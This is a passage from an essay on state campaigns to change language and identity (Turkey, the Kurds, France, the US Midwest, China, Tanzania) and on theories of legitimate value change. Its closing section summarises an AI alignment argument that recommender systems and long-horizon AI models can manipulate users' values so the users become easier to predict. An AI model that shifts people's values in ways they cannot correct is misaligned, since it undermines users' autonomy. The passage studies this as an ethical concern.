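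Turkey's reforms went faster and had far more official force behind them. Before 1928 people wrote Turkish in a form of the Arabic script, which had too few vowel signs for a language with eight vowels. In *The Turkish Language Reform*, Lewis (1999) notes that the same letters could mean either that Mehmed had become a pasha or that Mehmed Pasha had died. A commission proposed switching to a Latin alphabet over five to fifteen years, with both scripts in use at first. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder and president, replied that it would happen "either in three months, or not at all", according to New Lines Magazine's *How Turkey Replaced the Ottoman Language*. Parliament passed the law on 1 November 1928, and two months later the new letters were compulsory in schools, official documents and public communications.

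People resisted the new alphabet less than some of Atatürk's other reforms, mainly because few had an old script to unlearn. Only about 8% of the population could read in 1927. In an interview with Armstrong, *Hale Yılmaz on social transformation in republican Turkey*, the historian Hale Yılmaz explains that for most people the new alphabet was the first they learned, and that they saw literacy as part of being modern. Those who already read the old script often kept using it in private. Halil İnalcık, a leading historian, still sometimes wrote in it in the 1990s. Others never learned the new letters, so their ability to read became much less useful.

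Literacy in Turkey rose from 9% in 1924 to 65% in 1975, according to Freely's *Citizens Speak Turkish*. Supporters credit the new alphabet, which was certainly easier to learn, but Turkey also built schools in those years and taught conscripts to read. Yılmaz's *Learning to Read (Again)* (2011) cites an estimate that 34% of Ottoman subjects over ten could read in the mid-1890s, under the old script, and attributes the later fall in literacy mainly to war.

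Vocabulary reform began in earnest in 1932, when Atatürk founded a Language Society to replace words of Arabic and Persian origin. Provincial committees sent in some 130,000 words in local use, and scholars searched old texts for more. Newspapers and radio stations listed about a dozen "foreign" words a day and invited the public to suggest replacements, which produced 640 new words. According to Freely, the share of native Turkish words in newspapers rose from 35% in 1930 to 48% in 1935 and around 70% by the mid-1970s. By the early 1960s, young Turks needed a translation into current Turkish to follow the great speech Atatürk gave in 1927.

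Lewis calls the reform a "catastrophic success" because it worked but also killed many words for which nobody found a good replacement, and cut off the natural development of the Turkish of the 1920s and 1930s. The Turkish specialist Bengisu Rona, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *Pure speech and its day of political power* (2000), replied that younger people use the new language and see no catastrophe. Both could be right, since people do not usually miss a word they never knew. A more political loss is that very few people can now read anything Turks wrote before 1928 in the original. The New World's *The day Turkey's alphabet changed* argues that everyone else depends on historians and writers with an agenda, some of whom describe the Ottoman past as a lost Islamic utopia and others as a backward failure.

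In 1932, as part of the programme, the state ordered mosques to recite the call to prayer in Turkish instead of Arabic, and the response is unusually good evidence of what the majority would not accept. Azak's *Secularism in Turkey as a Nationalist Search for Vernacular Islam* describes a protest in the city of Bursa, arrests across the country, and a village where the older men made a boy recite the Turkish version because none of them wanted to learn it. A 1941 law set a penalty of up to three months in prison for reciting the call in Arabic. In 1949 two protesters recited the Arabic version from the gallery of the National Assembly.

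In May 1950, Turkey changed governments through a freely contested election for the first time. The new parliament's first action was to lift the ban on the Arabic call to prayer, but it kept the Latin alphabet. An earlier government had imposed both reforms without a vote, so the different outcomes suggest that the public had accepted the alphabet more than the ban. The comparison is imperfect because mosques could return to Arabic overnight, while returning to the old script would have made most of a generation illiterate. Even so, there is no comparable record of arrests and protests over the alphabet from the years when both reforms were in force.

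### The same programme for Turkey's Kurds

Turkish speakers had to learn new letters and words but kept their language, while the republic expected speakers of Kurdish, the country's second most widely spoken language, to give theirs up. Human Rights Watch's *Restrictions on the Use of the Kurdish Language* records that the state barred Kurdish from schools and public use, gave Kurdish villages Turkish names, and for decades officially described Kurds as "mountain Turks". The advocacy site Kurdish Academy's *Kurdish Language Policy in Turkey* reports that peasants who came to market risked a fine of five piasters for each Kurdish word, when a sheep cost fifty, and that schools punished pupils for speaking Kurdish during breaks, much as Norwegian schools did with Sámi.

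After the 1980 coup, the military government went further with Law 2932, which declared Turkish the mother tongue of all Turkish citizens. Cevik (2019) notes in *Kurdish Language Rights* that the law was aimed chiefly at Kurdish but did not name it. Turkey repealed it in 1991. Other rules survived, including an article of the constitution that forbids schools to teach any language except Turkish as a mother tongue, and a law against parties that claim minorities exist. When a Kurdish foundation tried to open a language course in Istanbul in 1997, police sealed the floor where it was to be held. Meanwhile, the country's two most elite universities taught in English and its most elite high school in French, so the state clearly did not object to every language other than Turkish.

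The campaign was neither accepted nor especially effective. In the late 1990s the minister responsible for the south-east said that a third of people there, and half of the women, did not speak Turkish. Human Rights Watch attributes this to poverty, traditional family structures and the army's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group. The campaign also produced a backlash, strengthening the identity it had tried to weaken. DISA's *Scar of Tongue* (2015) describes schooling in Kurdish as the central cultural demand of Kurds in Turkey.

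The demand has continued even though most of the bans have ended. Schools may now offer Kurdish as an optional subject, but in October 2026 an opposition MP complained of a teacher shortage and of textbooks that had not reached 86,000 pupils, according to bianet's *Kürtçe seçmeli ders kitapları 86 bin öğrenciye ulaştırılmadı* (2026). In July 2026, parliament sent back another MP's written question about why its records still call Kurdish "language X", according to bianet's *Kürtçe neden hâlâ 'X dili'?* (2026). Both MPs belong to DEM, which repeated its call for a constitutional right to mother-tongue education when the school year began, as Anka Haber's *DEM Parti* (2026) reports. In December, parliament set up a committee to monitor the peace process with the Kurds, but two opposition parties declined to join it, according to bianet's *Parliament sets up committee to monitor Kurdish peace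 process* (2026).

### Seven features compared

The table compares these cases with the coercive campaigns in Norway, North America, the Soviet Union and China. Turkey has two columns because its programme treated two groups so differently.

| Feature | Coercive campaigns | Indonesia (most regions) | Singapore | Turkey: Turkish speakers | Turkey: Kurds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for refusal (exit) | Lost pay, rations, schooling or liberty | Little, outside school and office | None in the home; Mandarin compulsory at school | Old script barred in public, common in private | Fines, prosecution, banned parties |
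| Children and families | Removal from home, or punishment for the home language | Regional languages allowed in early schooling | Children stay at home, but the campaign targets family speech | Day schools teach the parents' language in new letters | Pupils punished for the home language |
| Additive or subtractive | Subtractive | Additive | Adds Mandarin, pushes out other Chinese languages | Subtractive in writing, slower in speech | Subtractive |
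| Openness about the aim | Usually open, sometimes hidden later | Open | Open | Open | Partly hidden behind neutral wording |
| Voice of those affected | Little or none | Groups from several regions chose the language | Elections, but one dominant party | None at first, free elections from 1950 | Parties that raised the issue faced closure |
| Survival of rival sources | Banned, seized or closed | Regional languages and their arts continued | Off the air, alive in homes and clubs | Old books survive, few can read them | Publishing banned for long periods |
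| Reversibility | Laws repealed, losses mostly permanent | High while homes keep their languages | Falling as speakers age | Call to prayer reversed, script very hard to reverse | Some bans lifted, lost speakers not regained |

The Kurdish case most resembles the coercive campaigns and the Indonesian case resembles them least, but no single row of the table is enough to classify every case correctly.

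A campaign that punishes people can still be accepted later. In the late 1930s Brazil's government made schools teach in Portuguese and then banned foreign languages in public, even in church services. During the Second World War it jailed some people who did not speak Portuguese. Brazil apologised in 2024 for persecuting Japanese immigrants, but most descendants of the German and Italian settlers whom the campaign also targeted now regard themselves simply as Brazilian. When a campaign uses penalties, though, compliance does not show whether people agree or are afraid. A campaign can also burden people without legal penalties. A seventy-year-old Singaporean who spoke only Teochew broke no law, but was too old to learn Mandarin easily and could no longer follow the news.

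All three accepted campaigns worked through schools, so teaching children what their parents do not know does not make a campaign coercive. Taking children away from their families, or punishing them for talking as their parents do, is a better sign of coercion. That test is still incomplete, because Singapore took no children away, yet many children there ended up unable to talk to their grandparents.

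Turkey's new alphabet replaced the old script outright yet met little resistance, so the distinction between additive and subtractive campaigns doesn't fully explain which ones people accept. Few Turks could read, so few lost anything by the change. People seem to resist a loss in proportion to how many of them use the thing being taken away and how much it matters to them. That would explain why Turks fought over the call to prayer, which they heard five times a day, but not over the alphabet.

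Openness is not enough to make a campaign legitimate, since Pratt, Norway's parliament and the Soviet unveiling activists all pursued their aims in public. Concealment may be more informative, because it suggests that officials have given up justifying the aim to the people it affects. Norway's officials turned to concealment once the Sámi had organised, and Turkey's generals banned Kurdish without naming it in the law.

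Whether people had a say does not fully explain which campaigns they accepted. Atatürk changed Turkey's alphabet without giving anyone a say, and most people accepted it. Norway had elections, but the majority could outvote the Sámi. Indonesia did better because people from several regions helped choose a common language before there was a state that could impose it.

Rival sources can survive in spite of a government. Religious belief outlasted most of the Soviet Union's churches, but the campaign deserves no credit for that. In Turkey, by contrast, people accepted a reform that cut them off from their own archives. Their acceptance is weaker evidence because people who cannot read the old texts are badly placed to judge what the country gave up.

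Reversing a policy is easier than reversing its effects. Russia could clear the names of the priests whom the police had shot, but it could not bring them back to life. Turkey's switch to the Latin alphabet is nearly irreversible, but almost nobody wants to reverse it. Reversibility is most useful early on, while people are finding out whether a change was a mistake.

Benefits alone do not distinguish these campaigns from coercive ones, though defenders would probably list them as an eighth feature. Literacy and a common language are real benefits, and many parents wanted them for their children, but coercive campaigns offered benefits too. A scholar quoted by Human Rights Watch observes that Kurds who agreed to become Turks could reach the highest positions in the state, and Norwegian officials believed they were giving the Sámi equal citizenship. In both cases the state made people give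 up their identity for an equality that other citizens already had.

The first two rows combined fit these cases best. Where people largely accepted a campaign, most of them could keep their old ways at home during the change without unbearable hardship. Javanese families spoke Javanese, Hokkien families could speak Hokkien at dinner, and retired Ottoman officials kept their diaries in the old script. Sámi and Kurdish families could do this only by putting their children at a disadvantage or themselves at risk. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes were known in advance, and the features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from history alone how much each one contributes.

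### The objection from vanished losers

All of this depends on labelling some campaigns "accepted", and that label could be systematically wrong. A campaign may look accepted because the people who lost most from it no longer exist as a group that could complain. Even Norwegianisation might have looked accepted to someone judging by the 1950 census in Kvænangen.

This objection applies especially to Turkey. The Turkish-speaking majority that accepted the reforms was partly a product of earlier violence. The deportations and massacres that began in 1915 had destroyed most of Anatolia's Armenian population, and war and a population exchange with Greece had removed over a million Orthodox Christians by the mid-1920s. In 1927, 28% of Istanbul's residents still had a mother tongue other than Turkish, most often Greek, Armenian or Ladino, the Spanish-based language of the city's Jews. From 1928,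 student activists used signs to tell citizens to speak Turkish, and many municipalities fined people who did not. Most people in these communities later emigrated, and Turkish opinion surveys do not include their descendants in Athens or Tel Aviv.

Many other families stayed and shifted to Turkish. For a radio documentary about the language reform, Freely asked each interviewee which languages their family had spoken over three generations. Every one had at least one grandparent whose language was spoken only at home. In another family, refugees from Chechnya had taught their children Chechen, but those children never taught it to their own because they decided that was the only way to protect them from discrimination. Freely concludes that we will never know how much of the shift to Turkish came from patriotism, coercion, fear or parents' ambitions for their children.

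The objection is right that later opinion is weak evidence when a campaign has changed who is left to give an opinion, and whether approval counts if the campaign itself produced it is a separate question for theories of legitimacy. Historians can also use records of fines, arrests, newspaper bans and petitions from the time, when the people who lost out were still there. Most of the table's rows describe this kind of evidence. It also helps to check whether the people who stood to lose are still numerous enough to object. They are in Indonesia, where about four-fifths of the population still spoke mainly a language other than Indonesian at home in 2010, after a decade of voting in free elections. The Turks who lost their script also lived on for decades and published freely about it once censorship eased, so we can be fairly confident that the majority accepted the new alphabet.

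Acceptance is less certain in Singapore, because the best speakers of Hokkien and Teochew are old and few, though their grandchildren can still be asked and some are taking classes in those languages. Hardly any speakers of Turkey's smaller languages are left to ask, so their acceptance should be recorded as unknown.

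## What natural experiments show about state campaigns

From 1833, a French village with 510 inhabitants had to have a primary school for boys, while a village with 490 did not. Villages that close in size are similar on average, so if people in the slightly larger ones spoke more French seventy years later, the school law is the most likely reason. A study that uses a difference like this, which arose almost by chance, is called a *natural experiment*. It provides a comparison group, which the histories of Norway and Turkey lack.

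Economists call a comparison of places just above and just below a cut-off a *regression discontinuity*. Many policies have no cut-off, and then researchers often compare age groups instead. Suppose one state bans a language from its schools in 1919 and its neighbour does not. People who had already left school by 1919 escaped the ban in both states. The researcher works out how far the younger group differs from the older one in each state, and subtracts:

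effect = (younger − older, with the ban) − (younger − older, without the ban)

To take invented numbers, suppose the share volunteering for the army fell by 10 points from the older group to the younger in the state with the ban, and by 2 points in its neighbour. The *difference-in-differences* method subtracts the second fall from the first, giving an estimate that the ban lowered volunteering by 8 points. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the states, and the effect of anything that influenced young people equally in both. It cannot remove the effect of something else that influenced only the young in only one state, so the estimate depends on the assumption that, without the ban, volunteering would have changed by the same amount in both states.

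Both methods compare people who were more exposed to a policy with people who were less exposed. If a campaign changed everyone in a country equally, neither method would detect the change.

### The French school law of 1833

In 1794, during the Revolution, a report estimated that only 3 million of France's 29 million people could speak French. The rest spoke more than forty other languages and dialects, including Breton in the west and Occitan across the south. The Guizot law of 1833, named after the minister who wrote it, required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school for boys. One of Guizot's advisers wrote that each school should be "a colony of French language in a conquered land".

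In *French* (2023), Blanc and Kubo measured the law's effect using a survey of local speech. Between 1897 and 1901, Edmond Edmont, a linguist's assistant, travelled through 577 municipalities and wrote down how local people pronounced 1,920 words and phrases. Blanc and Kubo took fifty everyday words, such as "sky", "dog" and "rain", and counted how many sounds they would have to add, drop or change to turn the local form into the one used near Paris. They divided this count by the length of the longer form. In ordinary spelling, turning the southern *cel* into the French *ciel* takes one added letter out of four, which gives a distance of 0.25. A municipality's distance from French is the average over all fifty words, on a scale from 0 to 1.

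Linguistic distance from French was about 0.1, or roughly 20%, smaller in villages just above 500 inhabitants than in villages just below. Villages below the line were probably moving towards French as well, so Blanc and Kubo treat 20% as the minimum change in the larger villages since 1833. About three-quarters of the effect came from the language itself and the rest from pronunciation. The estimate depends on only 60 to 141 villages near the line, and its margin of error runs from about 10% to about 35%. But Blanc and Kubo found no such jump at other population sizes, and villages on either side of the line were similar in altitude, climate and distance from Paris.

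Before the law, about two-thirds of the villages near the line with surviving records already offered some teaching, though hardly any taught history or geography. Besides new school buildings, the law brought a national curriculum and state-approved textbooks. It also required every department, the French equivalent of a county, to run a college for teachers, and the number of colleges rose from three in 1828 to 72 in 1834. Blanc and Kubo think the new curriculum and the trained teachers mattered most, but they have no data to separate the effects of these from the effect of the schools themselves. An 1831 law also used the 500 line, to stop close relatives from sitting together on a local council, though it is hard to see how that would change the way people spoke.

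Attendance was voluntary until the 1880s, so the law could work only where local councils put effort into it and parents sent their sons. Its effect was larger where more people nearby had subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*, the great Enlightenment reference work, in the 1770s. Most subscribers were officials, lawyers and officers, the kind of people who sat on the councils that paid for schools and supervised teachers. A department's wealth made no difference. The effect was also larger where the number of pupils grew fastest after 1833, but this evidence is partly circular because a law that worked well would itself have attracted pupils. The law also changed speech more in departments with more steam power, which is better evidence of demand because schooling probably paid better there. Blanc and Kubo warn that these comparisons split an already small sample, but in *The Making of France*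 (2026) they still credit "knowledge elites" and the demand for education.

The law had less effect where most priests had refused to swear loyalty to the revolutionary state. In Morbihan, a Breton-speaking department with many such priests, the clergy, whom local people trusted, did not want schools to teach children French, fearing that it would expose them to dangerous books and to conversation with irreligious people.

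Teachers at the schools often hit children for speaking their own language, or made them carry a token of shame called the *symbole*. No law required this. The practice was especially common in Brittany and the Occitan south, and Occitan speakers still call the policy *vergonha*, "shame". France falls between Indonesia and Norway on the features that separate coercive campaigns from accepted ones, because attendance was voluntary but children who attended could be punished for speaking as their parents did.

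The 2023 paper also followed the villages into the twentieth century. Those just above the old threshold were more likely to be the birthplace of someone who received the Resistance Medal, awarded for courage against the German occupation, and less likely to be the birthplace of someone who joined the Gestapo, German intelligence or the Waffen-SS. Almost 30% of villages near the threshold had a medallist and only about 2% had such a collaborator, so the second result depends on very few people. Blanc and Kubo interpret both results as a stronger attachment to France. Schooling might also have helped people run a secret network or get their courage documented afterwards.

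In 1969 President de Gaulle held a referendum on giving more power to the regions. Blanc and Kubo found local results for parts of Lorraine and Provence, where support was 2 to 6 points lower in villages above the threshold. The referendum was also a vote on de Gaulle, who had promised to resign if he lost, so it is a rough measure of how people felt about Paris. Blanc and Kubo also suggest that without the school policy the referendum would have passed and the south would look more like Catalonia, but villages of about 500 people in two regions are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

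### The ban on German in Ohio and Indiana

In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. They had built a large network of church schools that taught in German, and public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis offered half a day of teaching in German. School officials liked these bilingual programmes because they drew children away from the church schools. Older Americans considered Germans loyal and quick to assimilate.

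That changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. A mob in Illinois hanged a German immigrant, Robert Prager. Iowa's governor declared that people should speak English in public places, on trains and over the telephone. Twenty-three states banned foreign languages in elementary schools between 1917 and 1923, either as the language of teaching or as a subject. Unlike most earlier laws, these covered private and church schools. Ohio and Indiana aimed their laws specifically at German. The Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923, but most church schools never went back to teaching in German.

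*Backlash* (Fouka 2016) compared the children of German immigrants in Ohio and Indiana with those across the border in Michigan and Kentucky, which had not banned German in schools. Within each state, it also compared children who were at school during the ban with people who had already left school. Census records showed whom they married and what they named their children, and army records from the Second World War showed who had volunteered.

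The ban had the opposite of its intended effect. People who had attended school under it were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the American army in a war against Germany. They also gave their children more German names, a difference Fouka compares to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. These figures come from the working paper. The published version, *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), reports all three effects in the same direction.

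Greater hostility towards Germans in Ohio and Indiana than in neighbouring states probably doesn't explain the backlash. Fouka points out that campaigns against German were about as intense in most Midwestern states, and that the outcome often depended on who happened to run the local schools. Older Germans in Ohio also lived through the same hostility, and the comparison between age groups takes this into account. But hostility may still explain part of the backlash, because children may have suffered more than adults from the hostility that came with the ban.

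Adults seem to have responded to the wartime hostility quite differently. *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination* (Fouka, 2019) found that German immigrants Americanised their own and their children's names and applied for citizenship in greater numbers. An official counting citizenship applications in 1918 would have thought the pressure was working. The decline in volunteering appeared only a generation later.

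The economists Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied English-only school laws nationwide, across all immigrant groups, and found almost no effect. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, the laws made children on average no more likely to speak English, stay in school or serve in the war. They did improve English literacy for some, such as children whose parents could not read or spoke little English. The average effect was small because most immigrant children were becoming American quickly anyway.

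An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. In Fouka's data, the backlash came from people with two German parents. Among those with one German parent, the backlash was weaker, or the ban even made them more American. Fouka finds no clear assimilation on average, but a wider gap between the two groups. A government that looked only at the average would conclude that its policy was harmless.

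### How parents can undo a campaign

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed the model that Fouka and many others use to explain such results. In it, a child can acquire a trait, such as a language or a religion, in two ways. The parents try to pass it on and succeed with probability *d*, which stands for their effort. If they fail, the child copies someone from the surroundings, where a share *q* of people have the trait. The chance that the child ends up with the parents' trait is therefore

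p = d + (1 − d)q

Suppose a German family lives in a mostly English-speaking town. The parents' effort gives them a *d* = 0.5 chance of passing on German ways, and if they fail, the child has a *q* = 0.1 chance of picking them up from others. The child's chance of growing up German is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the state then bans German from the schools, *q* halves to 0.05. With the same effort from the parents, the child's chance would fall to 0.525. But if the ban leads them to raise *d* to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, which is higher than if the state had left the schools alone.

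The parents can cancel the ban's effect with much less effort than that. Raising *d* from 0.5 to about 0.53 brings the chance back to 0.55, because the town contributed so little to passing on the trait before the ban. In a town where 80% of people share the trait, parents can make less effort, and with *d* = 0.2 the chance is 0.84. If a campaign halves *q* there, to 0.4, the parents have to raise *d* to 0.73 to keep the chance at 0.84. A campaign should therefore achieve more against a group that dominates its own surroundings than against a small minority that already relies on its families. Fouka found this pattern in the Midwest, where the backlash was larger in counties with a smaller share of Germans.

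The model also helps explain why a campaign would provoke a backlash and not just fail. Parents choose their effort by weighing its burden against how much they care about passing on the trait. If the burden rises with the square of effort, as is commonly assumed, the best choice is *d* = *k*(1 − *q*), where *k* measures how much they care relative to how burdensome effort is. When *q* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and *k* stays the same, the German parents raise *d* only from 0.5 to 0.53, and the child's chance of keeping the trait hardly changes. For *d* to reach 0.7, *k* has to rise by about a third. So parents replacing what the school used to provide can explain why a ban has no effect, but a large backlash requires *k* to rise, either because the ban makes parents care more about the identity under attack or because it makes passing it on easier, for example by leading churches and clubs to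 organise to help.

Both may have happened in the Midwest. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) gives direct evidence of compensation, using counts of pupils at church and Sunday schools between 1916 and 1921 and the share of church services held in German. The backlash was also larger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had long supported German schooling.

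Other explanations fit the same facts. People may identify more strongly with a group when outsiders attack it, whatever their parents do. Or, when belonging becomes harder, less committed members may leave, and those who remain may contribute more to the group. These explanations would call for different remedies, but marriage and army records don't show which is correct. Nobody has measured *d* directly, so the model describes how a backlash could arise but does not predict when one will.

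### New textbooks in China and new villages in Tanzania

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new senior high school textbooks, one group of provinces after another. Official documents set out the attitudes that the new politics course was supposed to produce. To test whether it produced them, Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They compared students who had entered high school just before the change in their province with those who had entered just after it.

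Students who had used the new books were more likely to see China's own system as democratic. Views of democracy moved by about 0.25 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the range to about the 60th percentile. Students also thought better of how China was governed and became more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. Some students may have learned the expected answers without believing them, especially since Peking University admits students who are good at learning what exams require. The survey measured attitudes within a few years of high school, and some of the change may have faded since.

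The reform shows how large an effect a government can have when nobody has much reason to resist. Pupils lost no language or custom, and the politics course was already compulsory under the old textbooks. Few pupils would have compared their textbook with the one the year above had used, and parents who didn't notice the change could not counteract it at home.

The evidence from Tanzania covers a much longer period. From 1970 to 1981 Julius Nyerere's government moved rural people into planned villages under a policy called *Ujamaa*, or "familyhood". The villages were usually within 8 kilometres of people's old homes, and by the end of 1976 they held more than 80% of the rural population. The move was compulsory, though in most places it met no violent resistance. From the fourth year of primary school, children took a new subject, Political Education, which put the nation above the tribe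 and used the ruling party's documents as teaching material.

*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from 2005 and 2008, more than twenty years after the policy ended. It compares people born from 1960 to 1971, who were young enough for the new lessons, with people born from 1948 to 1959, who were too old. It then tests whether the gap between the two groups was larger in districts that had moved more of their people into villages.

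For each additional standard deviation of resettlement, the younger group's identification with Tanzania over their own ethnic group was 0.23 SD stronger. The effect appeared only among people who had finished primary school, and it was very small for those who went to school well after the policy had ended. Men in the younger group were also 6 percentage points more likely to have married outside their ethnic group. Carlitz and colleagues found that better jobs, higher incomes and contact between ethnic groups did not explain this. People who had gone through the policy were, if anything, poorer.

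The same people were more deferential to the state. They agreed more strongly that citizens should respect authority rather than question their leaders (by 0.17 SD) and that the government should look after people as a parent looks after children (by 0.23 SD). They also seemed more willing to accept one-party rule and less likely to have joined with others to raise an issue, but both estimates are too imprecise to rely on. The policy did not increase trust in other ethnic groups, even though Nyerere had wanted a united people.

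The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The main sample has 849 people in 52 districts, and nearly all of those districts had moved most of their population. The average was 95%, with a standard deviation of only 8 percentage points. Carlitz and colleagues estimate that the difference between a fully resettled district and one with no resettlement would be as large as the difference between feeling mainly Tanzanian and feeling mainly a member of one's ethnic group. But even the least affected district had moved 52% of its people, so this comparison extrapolates beyond the data. The surveys also don't record where respondents grew up, and under strong assumptions migration could account for up to 36% of the effect. Finally, 59% of respondents believed that the government had sent the interviewer. The estimates allow for this belief, but it may still have affected answers about respect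 for authority.

This policy caused no backlash, although Ohio's much smaller intervention did. Carlitz and colleagues attribute this to several changes happening together. Resettlement broke up old networks, and the state replaced traditional leaders with officials and elected village councils at the same time as it took over the schools. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, the policy reduced *q* and probably kept *d* from rising, because the elders who might have organised a response had lost their position. Ohio's Germans still had their churches, newspapers and neighbours. Resettlement alone doesn't ensure success, though. Mozambique and Ethiopia also forced millions of people into villages, and both went through long civil wars.

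### When campaigns succeed, do nothing or cause backlash

Fouka's 2023 review suggests that campaigns through schools do better when their goals are attainable, when education and the majority identity bring large benefits, and when enforcement is strict. The first two conditions fit these cases. A boy in a French village with a steam-powered mill nearby could gain a lot from learning French and had few other ways to learn it. A German boy in Cincinnati could gain just as much from English, but he was already learning it, so he lost something through the ban and gained little from it. This is also the simplest explanation for why most English-only laws had no effect.

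It is less clear that strict enforcement works. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and France recovered them after the First World War. Dehdari and Gehring's *The Origins of Common Identity* (2022) compares municipalities on either side of the 1871 border, which had divided areas with a common history. Regional identity was stronger where people had lived under more repression from the nation states, and it remained so in the long run. They trace this largely to regionalist organisations that people founded there. In Tanzania, by contrast, the state had removed many of the leaders who might have founded such groups. Strictness may help a government only when it also prevents people from organising, because punishment alone gives them a reason to organise.

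Unlike most such campaigns, Catalonia's restored a language that had been excluded from schools under the Franco dictatorship. From 1983, the region's schools taught in Catalan again. Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who had more of their schooling in Catalan felt more Catalan and were more likely to vote for Catalanist parties, even if their parents had come from elsewhere in Spain. Most of those parents could have passed on a Spanish identity at home, but there is no sign that this cancelled the effect. Pupils still learned Spanish, so the change added a language without taking one away, as in Indonesia.

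Across these cases, campaigns tended to succeed when they offered something that people wanted and did not already have, or when they changed something that parents did not notice or could not replace. They did little when the change they sought was already happening. They provoked backlash when they attacked something people valued but left families, churches and associations able to defend it. These conditions were inferred from a small number of studies after the results were known, and nobody has tested them by varying one at a time. The studies also measured different things, and marriage and volunteering for a war are more direct evidence of a person's values than a local word for "sky", a vote or a survey answer about authority.

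### Why success does not make a campaign legitimate

A natural experiment estimates a policy's total effect on people, whatever methods produced it. French schools used both useful textbooks and tokens of shame hung around children's necks, and the 20% shift towards French doesn't show how much each contributed. Even if researchers could separate the two effects, finding that shaming children worked better would not be a reason to approve of it.

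Some of the conditions that help state campaigns succeed are themselves grounds for concern. Offering people a skill they want is easy to justify to them. But breaking up communities that might object, or changing textbooks in ways families won't notice, can work just as well, and both methods work by preventing the people affected from responding. A government that used these studies only to learn how to avoid backlash might conclude that it should be less open, or that it should dismantle associations before changing the schools.

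Backlash also does not show that a campaign was wrong. A state that opens its schools to girls, or to children of a despised caste, may provoke parents into defending the old order more fiercely. Their reaction is a drawback that a sensible government would try to reduce, but the children still have a claim to be at school.

Tanzania is the hardest case. Carlitz and colleagues describe their results as evidence that *Ujamaa* strengthened the "legitimacy" of the state. Social scientists often use that word for people's belief that a government has the right to rule, and in that sense the description is correct. The belief may also have done real good. Tanzania is one of the most ethnically diverse countries in the world and has had very little internal conflict, although the study does not test whether the policy is the reason. But the lessons that made people accept the state's authority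 also made them less inclined to question it. If we now ask them whether the government was right to resettle and teach them as it did, the teaching will have partly shaped their answers. Their approval still counts for something, because they know what their lives have been like, but it cannot settle whether the policy was justified.

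## Theories of when a change of values is legitimate

If the approval of people schooled by a state cannot settle whether the schooling was justified, as in Tanzania, we need another test. Philosophers have proposed several. Legitimacy might require that people can steer the change themselves, that they later endorse it for reasons of their own, or that the state keeps within certain limits. Or it might depend only on whether the new values are better than the old ones. We can set out each proposal as an argument and test it against a campaign whose course we know.

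### Whether people can steer and correct the change

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, starts from the fact that people's values change throughout their lives. Ammann calls the resulting difficulty the value change problem:

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.
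4. So developers must make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann calls a change of values illegitimate when people lack the ability to determine the change for themselves and correct its course, or when something seriously impedes that ability. This test depends on how the change happens, whatever the new values are. Ammann gives the example of two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz has something to offer, goes to concerts for several weeks and gradually comes to love it. The other joins a cult that drugs and manipulates its members into loving jazz. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so the objection to the cult must be that its members could not stop or redirect what was happening to them.

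By this test, Turkey's change of alphabet was illegitimate when it happened, because adults had no way to stop or amend the law, even though most of them did not mind it. The reform became less illegitimate after 1950, when voters could have reversed it and chose not to. But by then the change was very hard to undo, so voters had more control over the law than over its effects. It seems best to treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

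Ammann also considers it wrong to prevent a legitimate change, which helps to explain what was wrong with Sweden's nomad schools. A herder's child might have come to want a different life, and the state set out to prevent that. A theory that covered only the wrong of imposing new values would leave this out.

An obvious objection to Ammann is that people take on the values of their group all the time, usually without harm. A new employee may at first only pretend to share colleagues' enthusiasm for punctuality, and a few years later really be annoyed when people are late. They never decided to change, but few people would call them a victim. This is a good objection to theories that require people to choose or actively pursue each change in their values. It is a weaker objection to the requirement that people be able to correct a change, because the new employee can complain about the culture,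 keep their old friends or leave. The Coast Sámi of Kvænangen also began by pretending, when they hid Sámi things from outsiders, but if they stopped, they faced contempt and a worse start for their children. So being able to leave without intolerable consequences seems to matter more than noticing the change.

Children are a harder case for Ammann's account because no child steers how their first values form. Ammann lists parenting and education among the cases that still need work. One possible revision is to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question it later. This test would at least let us compare Norwegian boarding schools with ordinary French village schools, both of which gave children values they had not chosen.

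Ammann applies the account to whole populations through recommender systems, which choose the next video or post for each user. A company that wants to predict what people will watch can either learn more about them or make them easier to predict. Moritz Hardt and colleagues call a company's ability to change its users in this way "performative power". Ammann argues that a change in a population's values driven by such power is illegitimate, because people took no active part in it and the design of their choices made it harder to correct.

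A comment published with the essay disputes part of this. The commenter argues that most recommenders choose only the next item, so any convergence in their users' tastes is an accident, much like the effects of television. Systems trained to achieve results over many steps are different, because changing the user can become a means to a high score even when the company is benevolent. This distinction between drift and steering by a model matters for deciding who is responsible, but a user who cannot correct a change is no better off if it was accidental.

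The commenter also proposes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, in which developers would judge an AI system's actions by the values a person would have had without the system. The French villages of 490 people roughly illustrate this, since their inhabitants show what people in villages of 510 might have been like without the school law. But the views of villagers without a school were also shaped by others. In Morbihan, many of them trusted priests who feared what French books would do to them. The commenter also concedes that the test might rule out good changes that would never have happened without the system.

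### Later endorsement and Williams's test

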